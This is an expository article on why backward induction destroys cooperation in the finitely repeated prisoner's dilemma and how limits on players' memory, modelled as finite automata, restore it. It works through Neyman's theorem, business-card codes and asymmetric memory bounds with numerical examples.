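# Limited memory, limited computation and cooperation in games with a known end

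## Why does a known last round undo cooperation?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use it to model situations where self-interest prevents a shared gain, such as two firms setting prices or two rival states buying arms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The pair sometimes cooperated, although in theory they should have defected every time. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the game's name, in which a prosecutor invites two suspects in separate cells to confess.

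Flood and Dresher wanted to test John Nash's notion of equilibrium, and he sent them comments on a draft of their report. He observed that people cannot reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves. Decades later, game theorists formalized this point by asking whether players with limited memory or limited computing power could cooperate out of strict self-interest in a long game with a known end. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) gave the best-known positive answer. To see what such limits could change, we need to know why players without them cannot cooperate.

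With the payoffs that Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, uses, the game looks like this (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns Row one point more in either case, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. The same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Row can work out her choice from her own payoffs, without assuming anything about Column.

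Repeating the game seems to make cooperation possible, because a player can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next. The one-shot game is called the stage game, and the number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. After each round both players see what the other did, and each wants the highest total payoff over all T rounds.

### Backward induction

In a three-round game, the reasoning starts with the last round. The first two rounds can go in sixteen ways. Suppose both players cooperated twice, so that each has 6 points. Their final totals will be 9 each if both cooperate again, 7 each if both defect, and 10 for the defector and 6 for the cooperator if only one defects. These are the payoffs in the original table plus 6, and adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change which choice is better. A course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point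 for a two-round game, where each of the four possible first rounds leads to a last round that is the plain dilemma plus a constant. Both players therefore defect in round 3 after any of the sixteen histories.

In round 2, the only reason to cooperate would be to earn better treatment in round 3, but round 3 will bring each player 1 point regardless. If both cooperated in round 1, each player's total is the table's payoff for round 2 plus 3 points from round 1 and 1 from round 3. Those 4 extra points are again the same whatever the players choose, so both defect. In round 1, the later rounds will add 2 points to each player's payoff no matter what, so the totals are 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 6 for a lone defector and 2 for the victim. Both players therefore defect from the start and finish with 3 points each instead of the 9 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

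The same argument works for any number of rounds. Suppose that both players will defect from round k + 1 onwards whatever has happened. Then the choice in round k cannot affect anything later, so round k is a one-shot dilemma with constants added, and both players defect there too. Since both defect in the last round whatever has happened, they also defect in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Solving a game from its last decision back to its first is called backward induction, and the resulting collapse of cooperation in every round is called unraveling. In a game of 100 rounds, each player gets 100 points out of a possible 300. The average is exactly 1 point per round for any number of rounds T.

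### Every Nash equilibrium ends in the same place

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation that could come up. A pair of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium even if it includes foolish instructions for situations that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plan to defect always unless the other player cooperates in one particular round, say the fifteenth. A player who always defects never triggers the exception, so against that player the plan does as well as constant defection, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such cases. It requires the two strategies to be best replies to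 each other after every possible history of play, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce.

Backward induction shows that the finitely repeated dilemma has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players always defect. Nash equilibrium is a looser requirement that allows threats a player would not want to carry out, but a short proof shows that no Nash equilibrium of this game produces cooperation either.

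Suppose that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium in which someone cooperates with positive probability during play. Let t be the last round in which this can happen, and say that Row may cooperate then. After round t both players defect for certain, so Row earns exactly 1 in every remaining round. Suppose she instead defects at the point in round t where she would have cooperated, and keeps defecting to the end. She gains one point in round t whatever Column does. In each later round she still gets at least 1, however Column responds, because a player who defects never gets less. Her total is therefore higher, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

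The proof works because mutual defection gives Row a payoff of 1, which is also the lowest payoff Column can hold her to, so he cannot threaten her with anything worse. The argument also covers players who randomise. Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, adds that the result extends to correlated equilibria, in which the players may act on private signals from a common source. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) calls defection at each stage "the only Nash equilibrium", which is slightly imprecise, because the players defect at every stage in all equilibria but their strategies can differ in how they would respond to moves that never occur.

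Grim is the strategy of cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting in every later round. If both players use it in the three-round game, each gets 9 points. But Row can get 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 by cooperating twice and defecting in round 3, when Column has no rounds left in which to retaliate. If Column also plans to defect in round 3, Row gets 7 by keeping to her plan and 8 by defecting from round 2 onward. If Column also starts defecting in round 2, Row gets 5 by doing the same and 6 by defecting from the start. Each of these three changes gains Row one point if Column keeps to his plan, but when both players make all three, each gets 3 points instead of 9.

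### What the argument rests on

Backward induction requires that the players know which round is last, that they are rational, that both facts are common knowledge, and that they can use any strategy.

Common knowledge is a demanding condition. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In round 3 of the three-round game, Row does not need to know anything about Column. In round 2 she has to know that Column is rational, because otherwise she might hope that cooperating now would lead him to cooperate in round 3. In round 1 she has to know that Column knows she is rational, because only then is his defection in round 2 certain. Each additional round adds a layer of knowledge, so a hundred-round game requires ninety-nine layers.

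The induction works even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end. If they have common knowledge of some upper bound on the number of rounds, they would defect on reaching it, hence also one round earlier, and so on back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which traces this observation to a 1983 paper by Kavka, gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years. He and a customer can be sure that they will never do business more than 10<sup>12</sup> times, so they should cheat each other today. The example is more useful as a reason to doubt the assumptions than as a prediction of how shopkeepers behave. The common-knowledge condition is also mathematically fragile, since *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Neyman 1999) proved that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the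 number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

Philosophers and game theorists have argued over whether common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that it does in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The repeated dilemma described here is not such a game, because the players choose simultaneously in each round, but a version in which they take turns is. The difficulty arises when players make moves that the theory rules out. If both have cooperated for fifty rounds, the induction requires Row to believe that Column will defect in the next round because he is rational, even though, by the same theory, a rational player would have defected in all fifty. Ken Binmore has maintained since 1987 that rational players need not return to the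 backward-induction strategy after such a deviation.

Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution, which seems to contradict Aumann. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) found that both theorems are correct but rest on different interpretations of the claim that a player would act rationally at a point in the game that will never be reached. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (Winter and Eyal, 1994) identified the weakest condition that yields backward induction in Aumann's framework: each player must know that the players will be rational at later points of the game, but need not think that they were rational at earlier ones. This answers the objection in theory, but a player who has just watched fifty rounds of supposedly irrational play may not believe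 that the others will be rational later.

This dispute, however, does not affect the result about Nash equilibria. The proof in the previous section held Column's strategy fixed and compared two of Row's plans against it, so it did not depend on what anybody believes after a surprise. It does assume that each player's strategy is a best reply to what the other will actually do, which is itself a strong assumption. So doubts about backward induction may explain why actual players cooperate, but they do not make cooperation an equilibrium, which would require changing something in the game.

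One possible reason is that players are free to use any strategy. Row's profitable change of plan was to play exactly as before up to round t and then defect until the end. The proof assumes she can follow this plan, but a player with little memory may be unable to.

### The same game without an end

If the dilemma never ends, backward induction has no last round to start from. Total payoffs over infinitely many rounds are infinite, so theorists usually compare long-run average payoffs. Two grim players average 3. A player who defects against grim gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round, so their long-run average is at most 1. Grim is therefore a best reply to grim.

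Many other patterns of play are also equilibria. By the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, a pair of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game whenever some pattern of play produces it and each player gets at least what she can guarantee herself against the worst the other can do. In the dilemma that guaranteed level is 1, and theorists call payoffs at or above it individually rational. Rubinstein describes a construction in which the players repeat a fixed cycle of outcomes with the right average, and any departure from the cycle sets off permanent defection. If they alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which only Row defects, Row averages 3.5 and Column 1.5, and Column keeps to the cycle because departing from it would leave her with an average of 1. Constant defection by both, at 1 each,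 is also an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the good outcomes over the bad ones.

Games of uncertain length behave in much the same way, provided the end is never certain to be near. If the game continues with probability p after each round, a player facing grim expects 3/(1 − p) from always cooperating and 4 + p/(1 − p) from defecting from now on. With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good when p is at least one third. In his comments to Flood and Dresher, Nash had already distinguished between a fixed and an indefinite number of rounds, described grim, and observed that it is an equilibrium strategy in the indefinite case.

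The same contrast appears in related games. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a repeated donation game as a setting for agents built on large language models. In each round, one agent can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. No two agents meet twice, so only third parties can return a favour. If the number of rounds is finite and known, defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when every agent sees all actions. If there is no last round and all actions are still visible, agents can sustain cooperation as long as they value a payoff in the next round at least c/b times as much as the same payoff now. Constant defection is also still an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

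### Strategies as machines

Restricting the players' strategies requires a way to measure how complicated a strategy is, and the unrestricted set is enormous. A strategy must give an instruction for every sequence of moves the opponent might have made so far. There are 2<sup>t−1</sup> such sequences before round t, so a strategy for a game of T rounds contains 2<sup>T</sup> − 1 instructions. Each instruction is either to cooperate or to defect, so there are 2 to the power (2<sup>T</sup> − 1) different strategies. That gives 2 strategies for one round, 8 for two rounds, 128 for three, and a number with 308 digits for ten. Neyman calls this a double exponential in the number of repetitions, because the exponent also grows exponentially. He remarks that writing down the number of strategies for the hundred-round game would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

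Most of these strategies are patternless lists that no one could describe, let alone follow. The standard way to single out the manageable ones is to write a strategy as a finite automaton, or machine, which has four parts:

- a finite set of states;
- an initial state, in which the machine starts;
- an action for each state, here to cooperate or to defect;
- a transition rule, which gives the next state for each present state and each move that the opponent might make.

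A machine's size is its number of states. These states are its only memory, because two histories that lead to the same state lead to the same behaviour from then on. Rubinstein stresses that the machine is an abstract description of how a player decides, and that players don't need to have such a device.

Constant defection takes one state, in which the machine always defects. Grim takes two. It starts in a friendly state, where it cooperates until the opponent defects, and then moves to a punishment state, where it defects forever, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, also has two states. It differs from grim only in that it returns from the punishment state to the friendly one when the opponent cooperates. Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when it won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer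 tournaments. In the infinite game it is a Nash equilibrium against itself, but in general not a subgame-perfect one. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat machines take turns defecting and average 2 each, and the injured player would do better to return to 3 by ignoring the defection.

A player who uses machines may also randomise among them. Before the game she draws one machine from a list, with probabilities she chooses, and that machine plays the whole game by its fixed rules. Her opponent may know the probabilities but does not see the draw. Suppose Row tosses a coin to choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, and her opponent plays tit-for-tat for three rounds. She gets 9 with tit-for-tat and 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 with constant defection, or 7.5 on average. A limit on size applies to each machine, not to the number of machines on the list. Randomising among machines differs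 from using one machine that tosses a coin in every round. In an endless game, such a machine can play randomly forever with a single state, whereas any two machines with fixed rules must eventually repeat a cycle no longer than the product of their sizes.

Limiting the number of states greatly reduces the number of possible strategies. With two states there are at most 64 ways to fill in the actions and transitions, and with ten states about 10<sup>23</sup>, while the number of unrestricted strategies for ten rounds has 308 digits. But which strategies are missing matters more for cooperation than how many. The unraveling starts with a very simple plan, which is to cooperate with a cooperative opponent for T − 1 rounds and then defect. This plan only requires counting the rounds, but a machine counts with its states, so it needs T of them. With fewer, a machine that has cooperated for T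 − 1 rounds must have returned to an earlier state by the last round. It is then in a loop where every state prescribes cooperation, so it cooperates in the last round too.

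## How can a limit on memory keep cooperation alive to the end?

When both players' machines have fewer than T states, neither can cooperate until the last round and then defect, so it is an equilibrium for both to play grim. Much larger machines can also cooperate in equilibrium, but only if each player makes the other use up its memory on something other than counting rounds.

### Fewer states than rounds

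Suppose that each machine may have at most T − 1 states and that both players use grim. They cooperate throughout and earn 3T points each. If Row switches to another machine that never defects, she still earns 3T. If the new machine does defect, let t be the first round in which it does so. Row earns 3 points in each of the t − 1 rounds before that and 4 points in round t. Column then defects for the rest of the game, so she earns at most 1 point in each of the remaining T − t rounds. Her total is at most

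3(t − 1) + 4 + (T − t) = 3T + 1 − 2(T − t).

Defecting therefore changes her total by at most 1 − 2(T − t). She loses at least one point if she first defects in round T − 1, and more if she starts earlier, so she can gain only if she first defects in round T.

But a machine needs t different states to defect for the first time in round t. If it returned to an earlier state while Column was still cooperating, it would keep repeating the same cooperating states and never defect. Permitted machines have fewer than T states, so none can wait until round T to defect. Every permitted machine that defects against grim loses at least one point compared with cooperating throughout, so grim is a best reply to grim.

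For a game of 100 rounds the numbers are as follows.

| Row's first defection | Most she can earn | Change from 300 | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| round 1 | 103 | −197 | 1 |
| round 50 | 201 | −99 | 50 |
| round 99 | 299 | −1 | 99 |
| round 100 | 301 | +1 | 100 |

A limit of 99 states removes only the last row, the only one with a gain. A limit of 100 restores it, because a 100-state machine can pass through 99 cooperating states and end in a defecting one. It can also jump to that last state as soon as the opponent defects. Against grim it earns 301. If both players use it, each earns 298, but either could earn 299 by starting to defect in round 99, so cooperation begins to unravel again.

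The limit can also be too tight. With one state, a player can only always cooperate or always defect, so the whole game is a single prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by T. Grim needs a second state to punish defection. The limit must therefore be between 2 and T − 1, which requires at least three rounds. In the three-round game of the previous section, two-state machines can earn 9 points each in equilibrium, because the plan that earned 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 needs three states.

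*Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from a computer science course at the University of Illinois, gives the same range for tit-for-tat. Suppose Row defects for k rounds against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation. She earns 4 points in the first round of defection, 1 in each of the other k − 1, and 0 in the round when she cooperates again. Her total is k + 3 points, but steady cooperation would have earned her 3k + 3 over the same rounds. She could gain only by defecting once, in round T, and her machine has too few states to do that.

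This proof depends on the machines having fixed rules. In a game of four rounds with a limit of three states, Row can do better against grim if her machine changes state at random. Suppose it has two cooperating states followed by a defecting one, and after each round in a cooperating state it moves to the next state with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays where it is. Against grim, it can't defect before round 3. It first defects in round 3 with probability 1/16, which loses her a point, and in round 4 with probability 3/32, which gains her one. On average, Row earns 1/32 of a point more than the 12 she would get by playing grim herself. Random delays can thus partly make up for missing states. Neyman discusses machines of this kind in his survey and suggests, without a proof, that his more elaborate equilibrium for large machines remains an equilibrium when they are allowed.

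The abstract of Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* allows for bounds that are "possibly very large". Some summaries of his work mention only small machines. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), for example, describes his result as one about machines with at least two states and fewer states than rounds. That narrower result would be of limited interest, because in a 100-round game it excludes anyone who can count to 100.

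### More states than rounds

If both machines can have T or more states, two players who each pick a single machine can't sustain any cooperation. As in the previous section's proof, whoever cooperates in the last round where anyone does would gain by defecting from that round on. Two fixed machines determine every move of the game, so the player can do this with a list of moves that ignores what the opponent does. The list needs at most T states, so it fits within the limit.

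Any cooperation therefore requires at least one player to choose at random among several machines, so that no single list of moves suits all of them. Golbeck (2005), in *Finite Automata to Represent Bounded Rationality*, points out that even then the players can't be certain to cooperate in every round. If they were, a player could cooperate for T − 1 rounds and then defect, which would beat every machine the opponent might have drawn. A cooperative equilibrium therefore has to contain some moves that a player can't predict before the game.

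Such equilibria exist and can come close to full cooperation, according to Neyman's theorem of 1985. For every positive integer k, there is a number T<sub>0</sub> such that the following holds for every horizon T of at least T<sub>0</sub>. If both state bounds lie between T<sup>1/k</sup> and T<sup>k</sup>, the game has an equilibrium in which the players randomize over machines and each player's average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

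With k = 3 and the payoffs used here, each player averages at least 2⅔ points per round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the permitted bounds would run from 10 states to a billion. The theorem gives no value for T<sub>0</sub>, so 1,000 rounds may not be enough. A larger k widens the range of bounds and brings the payoff closer to 3, but may require a longer game. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, illustrate the scale of the result with 1,000,000 states for 100 repetitions, which is T<sup>3</sup>.

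Aumann and Sorin also observe that having machines play the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't force it. Any machine can defect in every round, and doing so is still the best reply to an opponent who does the same. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones that the theorem establishes.

Neyman's paper is only three pages long. Golbeck says that Neyman claimed the general theorem and that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis later proved it in *On complexity as bounded rationality* (1994). Neyman's fuller treatment, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), covers two-person games in general, including the prisoner's dilemma.

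### How a random code fills the memory

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis built their equilibrium around what the Illinois slides call business cards. A card is a random string of d moves, which serves as an opening code. Each player draws one before the game by drawing a machine with that card built into it. Play then goes through four stages:

1. In the first d rounds, each player plays the moves on his or her card, and the other player's machine records them.
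2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in points that the cards have caused.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They read back the two cards in combined form, and then return to stage 3. The last two stages alternate until the game ends.

If a player makes a wrong move after the cards have been exchanged, the other defects for the rest of the game.

The second stage is needed because a player will only randomise among plans that are equally good for her. Without it, Row would always choose a card full of defections, since defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round. With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, the players can make all cards equally good by playing the opposite of their cards in the second stage. If both cooperated in a round of the exchange, they earn 3 each and then 1 each. If both defected, they earn 1 each and then 3 each. If only Row defected,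 she earns 4 and then 0, while Column earns 0 and then 4. Each pair of rounds brings both players 4 points whatever the cards contain, so no card is better than another.

To read back the cards, both players cooperate where the two cards have the same move and defect where they differ, an operation computer scientists call XOR. Since both players then make identical moves, neither earns more than the other. Row has her own card built in, but she can produce the combined string only if her machine still stores Column's card. If it has lost the card, it will eventually make a wrong move.

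All this uses up memory because Column's card could be any of 2<sup>d</sup> strings. Row's machine has to store that string throughout the long stretches of cooperation, so it needs a separate loop of states for each possible card. Each game uses only one loop, but Row has to choose her machine before she knows which loop she will need. If she also wants it to count the rounds, she has to take states from some of the loops, and she will then fail the check if Column holds a card whose loop has lost states.

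### An example with 1,000 rounds and 4,000 states

In this example, the game lasts 1,000 rounds and each machine has up to 4,000 states. Each card has six moves, so there are 64 possible cards, all equally likely. A loop takes 50 rounds: 43 rounds of cooperation, one round in which both players defect to mark the start of the read-back, and six rounds for the read-back. Without the marker, two combined strings that each have a single defection, but in different places, would produce the same cycle of moves shifted in time, so one loop of states could serve for both.

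| Stage | Rounds | States needed | Average points for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging cards | 1–6 | 63 | 12 |
| Evening out | 7–12 | 384 | 12 |
| 19 full loops | 13–962 | 3,200 | 2,698 |
| Last stretch of cooperation | 963–1,000 | none new | 114 |
| Punishment | (not used) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,648 | 2,836 |

Recording Column's card takes 63 states because the machine must distinguish every way the card could begin, with the number of states doubling each round from one in round 1 to 32 in round 6. Evening out takes 64 states in each of six rounds, and the loops take 3,200 states (64 times 50). In a full loop, each player earns 129 points from the cooperative stretch, 1 from the marker and an average of 12 from the read-back, where cooperation and defection are equally likely. The average over the whole game is 2.836 points per round, compared with 3 if both players always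 cooperate and 1 if both always defect.

Both players are supposed to cooperate in the last 38 rounds, so, as with grim, a first wrong move before round 1,000 loses at least a point, and only a defection in round 1,000 gains one. To time that defection against one particular card, Row's machine must replace the 50-state loop for that card with a count. A plain count uses 988 states, one for each round from 13 to 1,000. Some of these might also serve as states in other loops, but never more than the last 99. Up to round 901, the machine still has at least 99 rounds of correct play ahead of it, and any 99 consecutive rounds contain one complete loop. A state that leads to the right moves for one card will therefore lead to wrong moves for any other. A state that leads to a defection 99 rounds later also can't be used when 149 rounds remain, because the defection would come too early.

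So the count needs at least 889 states. The 63 other loops need 50 states each, which brings the total to 4,039 and exceeds the limit. Row must therefore neglect at least one card to count for another. She saves states on a card only if her machine makes a wrong move against it by round 160, after which Column defects to the end. She then loses at least 1,451 points whenever Column holds the neglected card. The count gains her one point whenever he holds a card she can count for, and 4,000 states are enough for at most four such counts. Since all cards are equally likely, her average loss is larger than her average gain, and no permitted machine does better than correct play. The same is true for Column, so these random choices form an exact equilibrium.

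The limit on states constrains Row only because she has to be ready for any of 64 cards. If Column always used the same card, Row would need only one loop of 50 states and would have thousands of states to spare. She could then replace the loop with a count of the rounds and collect the extra point in round 1,000.

The design also has to suit the size of the machines. With 4,586 states, Row could keep the other 63 loops and count rounds for one card, gaining a point whenever Column drew it. Players with larger machines need longer cards, but not much longer, because each extra move doubles the number of loops. About 24 moves would be enough to use up a billion states with loops of 50 rounds. Machines can therefore have far more states than the game has rounds and still have none left for counting. But if their size grows exponentially with the length of the game, the cards become too long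 to fit into it.

The players have to keep checking the cards until the end. Suppose they had cards of 24 moves, of which there are almost 17 million, and read them back only once, finishing in round 98. Row's machine would then no longer need to keep track of Column's card, and all its loops could lead into one shared count of the remaining 902 rounds. She could free enough states for this count by neglecting 19 cards. The chance that Column holds one of those is about one in 900,000, so neglecting them loses her a small fraction of a point on average, while the count gains her a full point against almost every card. With repeated checks, she needs a separate count for each card, and neglecting 19 cards frees enough states for only one count.

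### Other versions of the code

Several researchers have since looked for more efficient codes. In *Communication and Automata* (2001), Urbano and Hernandez also have the players exchange messages and then coordinate their play, using the smallest sufficient set of messages. Their *Codification schemes and finite automata* (2006) applies coding theory to improve the state bounds in Neyman's 1998 paper.

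In all these constructions the players communicate through their moves, which lowers their payoffs. In the thousand-round example, the exchange of cards, the evening out and the read-backs reduce each player's total from 3,000 points to 2,836. In *Small talk and cooperation*, Zemel (1989) gave the machines a separate channel for messages that don't affect payoffs.

If the players in the example can also send a one-bit signal with each move, they can exchange their cards and read them back by signal, using the same loops of 50 rounds, while they cooperate in every round. They no longer need to even out the points, because the signals don't affect them. Each player earns the full 3,000 points, and a machine with 4,000 states still can't keep up the signals for 63 cards while it counts the rounds for the remaining one. Without signals, machines of this size couldn't sustain cooperation in every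 round, since a plain list of moves would beat it. Here the list fails because it doesn't include the right signals. Signals that don't affect payoffs can thus support more cooperation than Neyman's setting allows, because they give the machines something to remember.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the main drawback of the whole approach is that such models usually obtain cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that it needs all its power to follow it. That is a fair description of the business cards, whose only purpose is to occupy memory. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns what can be an equilibrium, but it is a reason to doubt that the theorem explains why people or programs cooperate. When both machines are smaller than the number of rounds, grim or tit-for-tat is enough to sustain cooperation, and neither player has to fill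 the other's memory.

In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, another set of slides from the Illinois course, Yue and Mengrui call the theorem "kind of 'fragile'" because a player with a larger machine could earn more. In the example above, a player who secretly had 5,000 states would have enough to count the rounds. The code also does not tolerate errors, since one mistaken move leads to defection for the rest of the game.

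Another difficulty is that the players must agree on the code before they start. They need the same card length, the same loop and the same way of combining the cards, and the theorem does not show how they would come to share them. If Row expects cards of six moves and Column expects seven, each will soon mistake the other's moves for errors, and they will defect for nearly all of the 1,000 rounds.

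## How large may the limit be, and what if one player has more memory?

Each extra move on a business card doubles the number of loops, so machines with m states need cards of at most about log<sub>2</sub> m moves. If both machines may have T<sup>3</sup> states in a game of 1,000 rounds, a card has at most 30 moves. Exchanging the cards and evening out the points then takes up to 60 rounds, or 6% of the game. In a game of a million rounds, the cards have at most 60 moves and these two stages take about 0.01% of the game. Their share becomes negligible in long games if log m grows more slowly than T. Mathematicians call such a bound on m subexponential, and examples include every fixed power of T and 2<sup>√T</sup>.

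### Where cooperation ends

In his survey, Neyman gives a general theorem for two-player games. Let m<sub>1</sub> be the state bound of the smaller machine and m<sub>2</sub> that of the larger. Suppose that m<sub>1</sub> grows without limit as the game gets longer, and that

log m<sub>2</sub> / min(m<sub>1</sub>, T) → 0.

If the logarithm of the larger memory bound becomes negligible compared with both the number of rounds and the smaller bound, the equilibrium payoffs per round converge to those of the infinitely repeated game with no limit on memory.

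A long prisoner's dilemma with a known end therefore has equilibria close to every outcome that the folk theorem allows in the endless game, including 3 points each, 3.5 for one player and 1.5 for the other, and 1 each.

Another theorem in the survey bounds how large the limit may be. For every game there is a constant c such that, if the limit on each machine is at least exp(cT) states, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those of the unrestricted finite game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect in every round.

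A strategy for T rounds has 2<sup>T</sup> − 1 instructions, one for each possible history of the opponent's moves, and 2<sup>T−1</sup> of them are for the last round alone. A machine with one state for each history can carry out any strategy, so a limit of that many states excludes nothing. The constant c can be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, since exp(0.69… × T) equals 2<sup>T</sup>.

| Rounds (T) | T<sup>3</sup> | States that are enough for every strategy (2<sup>T</sup> − 1) |
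|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

The range of limits that let a machine count the rounds but not carry out every strategy is vast in a game of 100 rounds and very small in a game of ten. A machine needs fewer than 2<sup>T</sup> − 1 states, because histories that call for the same behaviour from then on can share a state. Neyman notes that the smallest machine for a strategy has exactly one state for each different way the strategy can continue. In the last round a strategy can only continue by cooperating or defecting, so two states can replace 512. In the second-to-last round there are eight possible continuations. Over all ten rounds, sharing states reduces the total from 1,023 to at most 265. A limit of T<sup>3</sup> = 1,000 states therefore excludes no strategy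 in a ten-round game, and both players defect throughout. The theorems about polynomial bounds concern long games and do not support cooperation in short ones.

Bounds such as 2<sup>T/10</sup> grow exponentially, but too slowly to allow every strategy. Neither theorem applies if both machines have such bounds. The business cards suggest that cooperation would shrink gradually. With 2<sup>100</sup> states in a game of 1,000 rounds, each card would be somewhat under 100 moves long. Exchanging the cards and evening out the points would take almost a fifth of the game, and every read-back would take nearly 100 more rounds.

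### Only the smaller machine needs a limit

Unraveling is certain to return only if both machines are exponentially large. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a subexponential bound on one player's machine is enough for cooperation, however many states the other player's machine has.

A player with unlimited memory can count the rounds and will defect in the last one, because no later round is left in which he could be punished. But cooperation unravels only if the other player responds by defecting one round earlier, and to do that she needs to count too.

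A 100-round game shows how this works. Let Row's machine have at most 98 states and Column's any number from 100 upwards. Row plays grim. Column also cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, except that he defects in round 100 in any case. He earns 3 × 99 + 4 = 301 points, the most that anybody can get against grim, so more memory would not help him. Row earns 3 × 99 + 0 = 297. She would like to get in first, and these are her options:

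| Row's first defection | Row's total | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| never | 297 | 1 |
| round 97 | 295 | 97 |
| round 98 | 297 | 98 |
| round 99 | 299 | 99 |
| round 100 | 298 | 100 |

Row's two profitable options need 99 and 100 states. With 98 she can do no better than grim, so the two strategies are an equilibrium. With his extra memory, Column scores one point more than under full cooperation, and Row scores three fewer. If Row had 99 states, she would defect from round 99, Column would then prefer to defect from round 98, and cooperation would start to unravel.

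The same reasoning applies to the business cards. In the example with 1,000 rounds, suppose that Row still has 4,000 states but Column has no limit. Column draws a random card as before, follows the code for 999 rounds and defects in round 1,000. He earns 2,837 points on average and Row 2,833, compared with 2,836 each when both had 4,000 states. If he started defecting a round earlier, he would get 4 + 1 = 5 points in the last two rounds instead of 3 + 4 = 7.

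Row could gain two points by defecting from round 999, but to time this for one of Column's 64 cards, she must neglect another. If Column holds the neglected card, she loses at least 1,448 points. With 4,000 states, she can count rounds for at most four cards, and each count gains her at most two points when its card comes up. Since all the cards are equally likely, she does better to follow the code and accept the loss in the last round. The code has to fill only Row's memory. Column follows it because she would punish him for deviating, and he can use his spare states only to defect once at the end.

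Neyman's theorem for this case requires only that m<sub>1</sub> grows without limit and that log m<sub>1</sub> / T → 0. It comes with two conditions on payoffs. The first is that the game must offer the smaller player more than she can guarantee herself. Neyman gives the following game as an example where it doesn't:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
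| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row can secure 1 in every round by playing bottom, and she can never get more. If Column's memory is large enough for every history, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 each. If Row played top in the last round, Column would play left and Row would get 0. She couldn't make up for that loss in earlier rounds, because she never gets more than 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row earns 3 in each of the first 99 rounds, which more than makes up for the 0 in the last.

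The second condition, which concerns punishment, is that the outcome must give the larger player at least what he could get if he knew the smaller player's move in advance. This changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection holds him to 1 whether he expects it or not, and a machine needs only one state to always defect. Each player can also guarantee herself 1, so equilibrium payoffs can't fall below that level. The equilibrium payoffs therefore converge to the full set for the endless game, however large the second machine is. In other games, the harshest punishment is to play unpredictably, so its effect depends on whether an opponent with more memory can learn to predict the smaller machine.

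### How much memory does it take to predict an opponent?

In the early 1950s, when engineers were playing tic-tac-toe on SEAC, an early American computer, Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would make of a fair game that becomes unfair because the players' programs limit them. His conversations with Neyman in 1983 led Neyman to pose this as a mathematical problem, which Elchanan Ben-Porath solved.

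The simplest example is matching pennies. Row and Column each show heads or tails. Column wins a point from Row if the coins match, and Row wins a point from Column if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If Row tosses her coin, Column wins half the time whatever he does, so the value of the game is 0. If Column knew Row's move in advance, he would win a point in every round.

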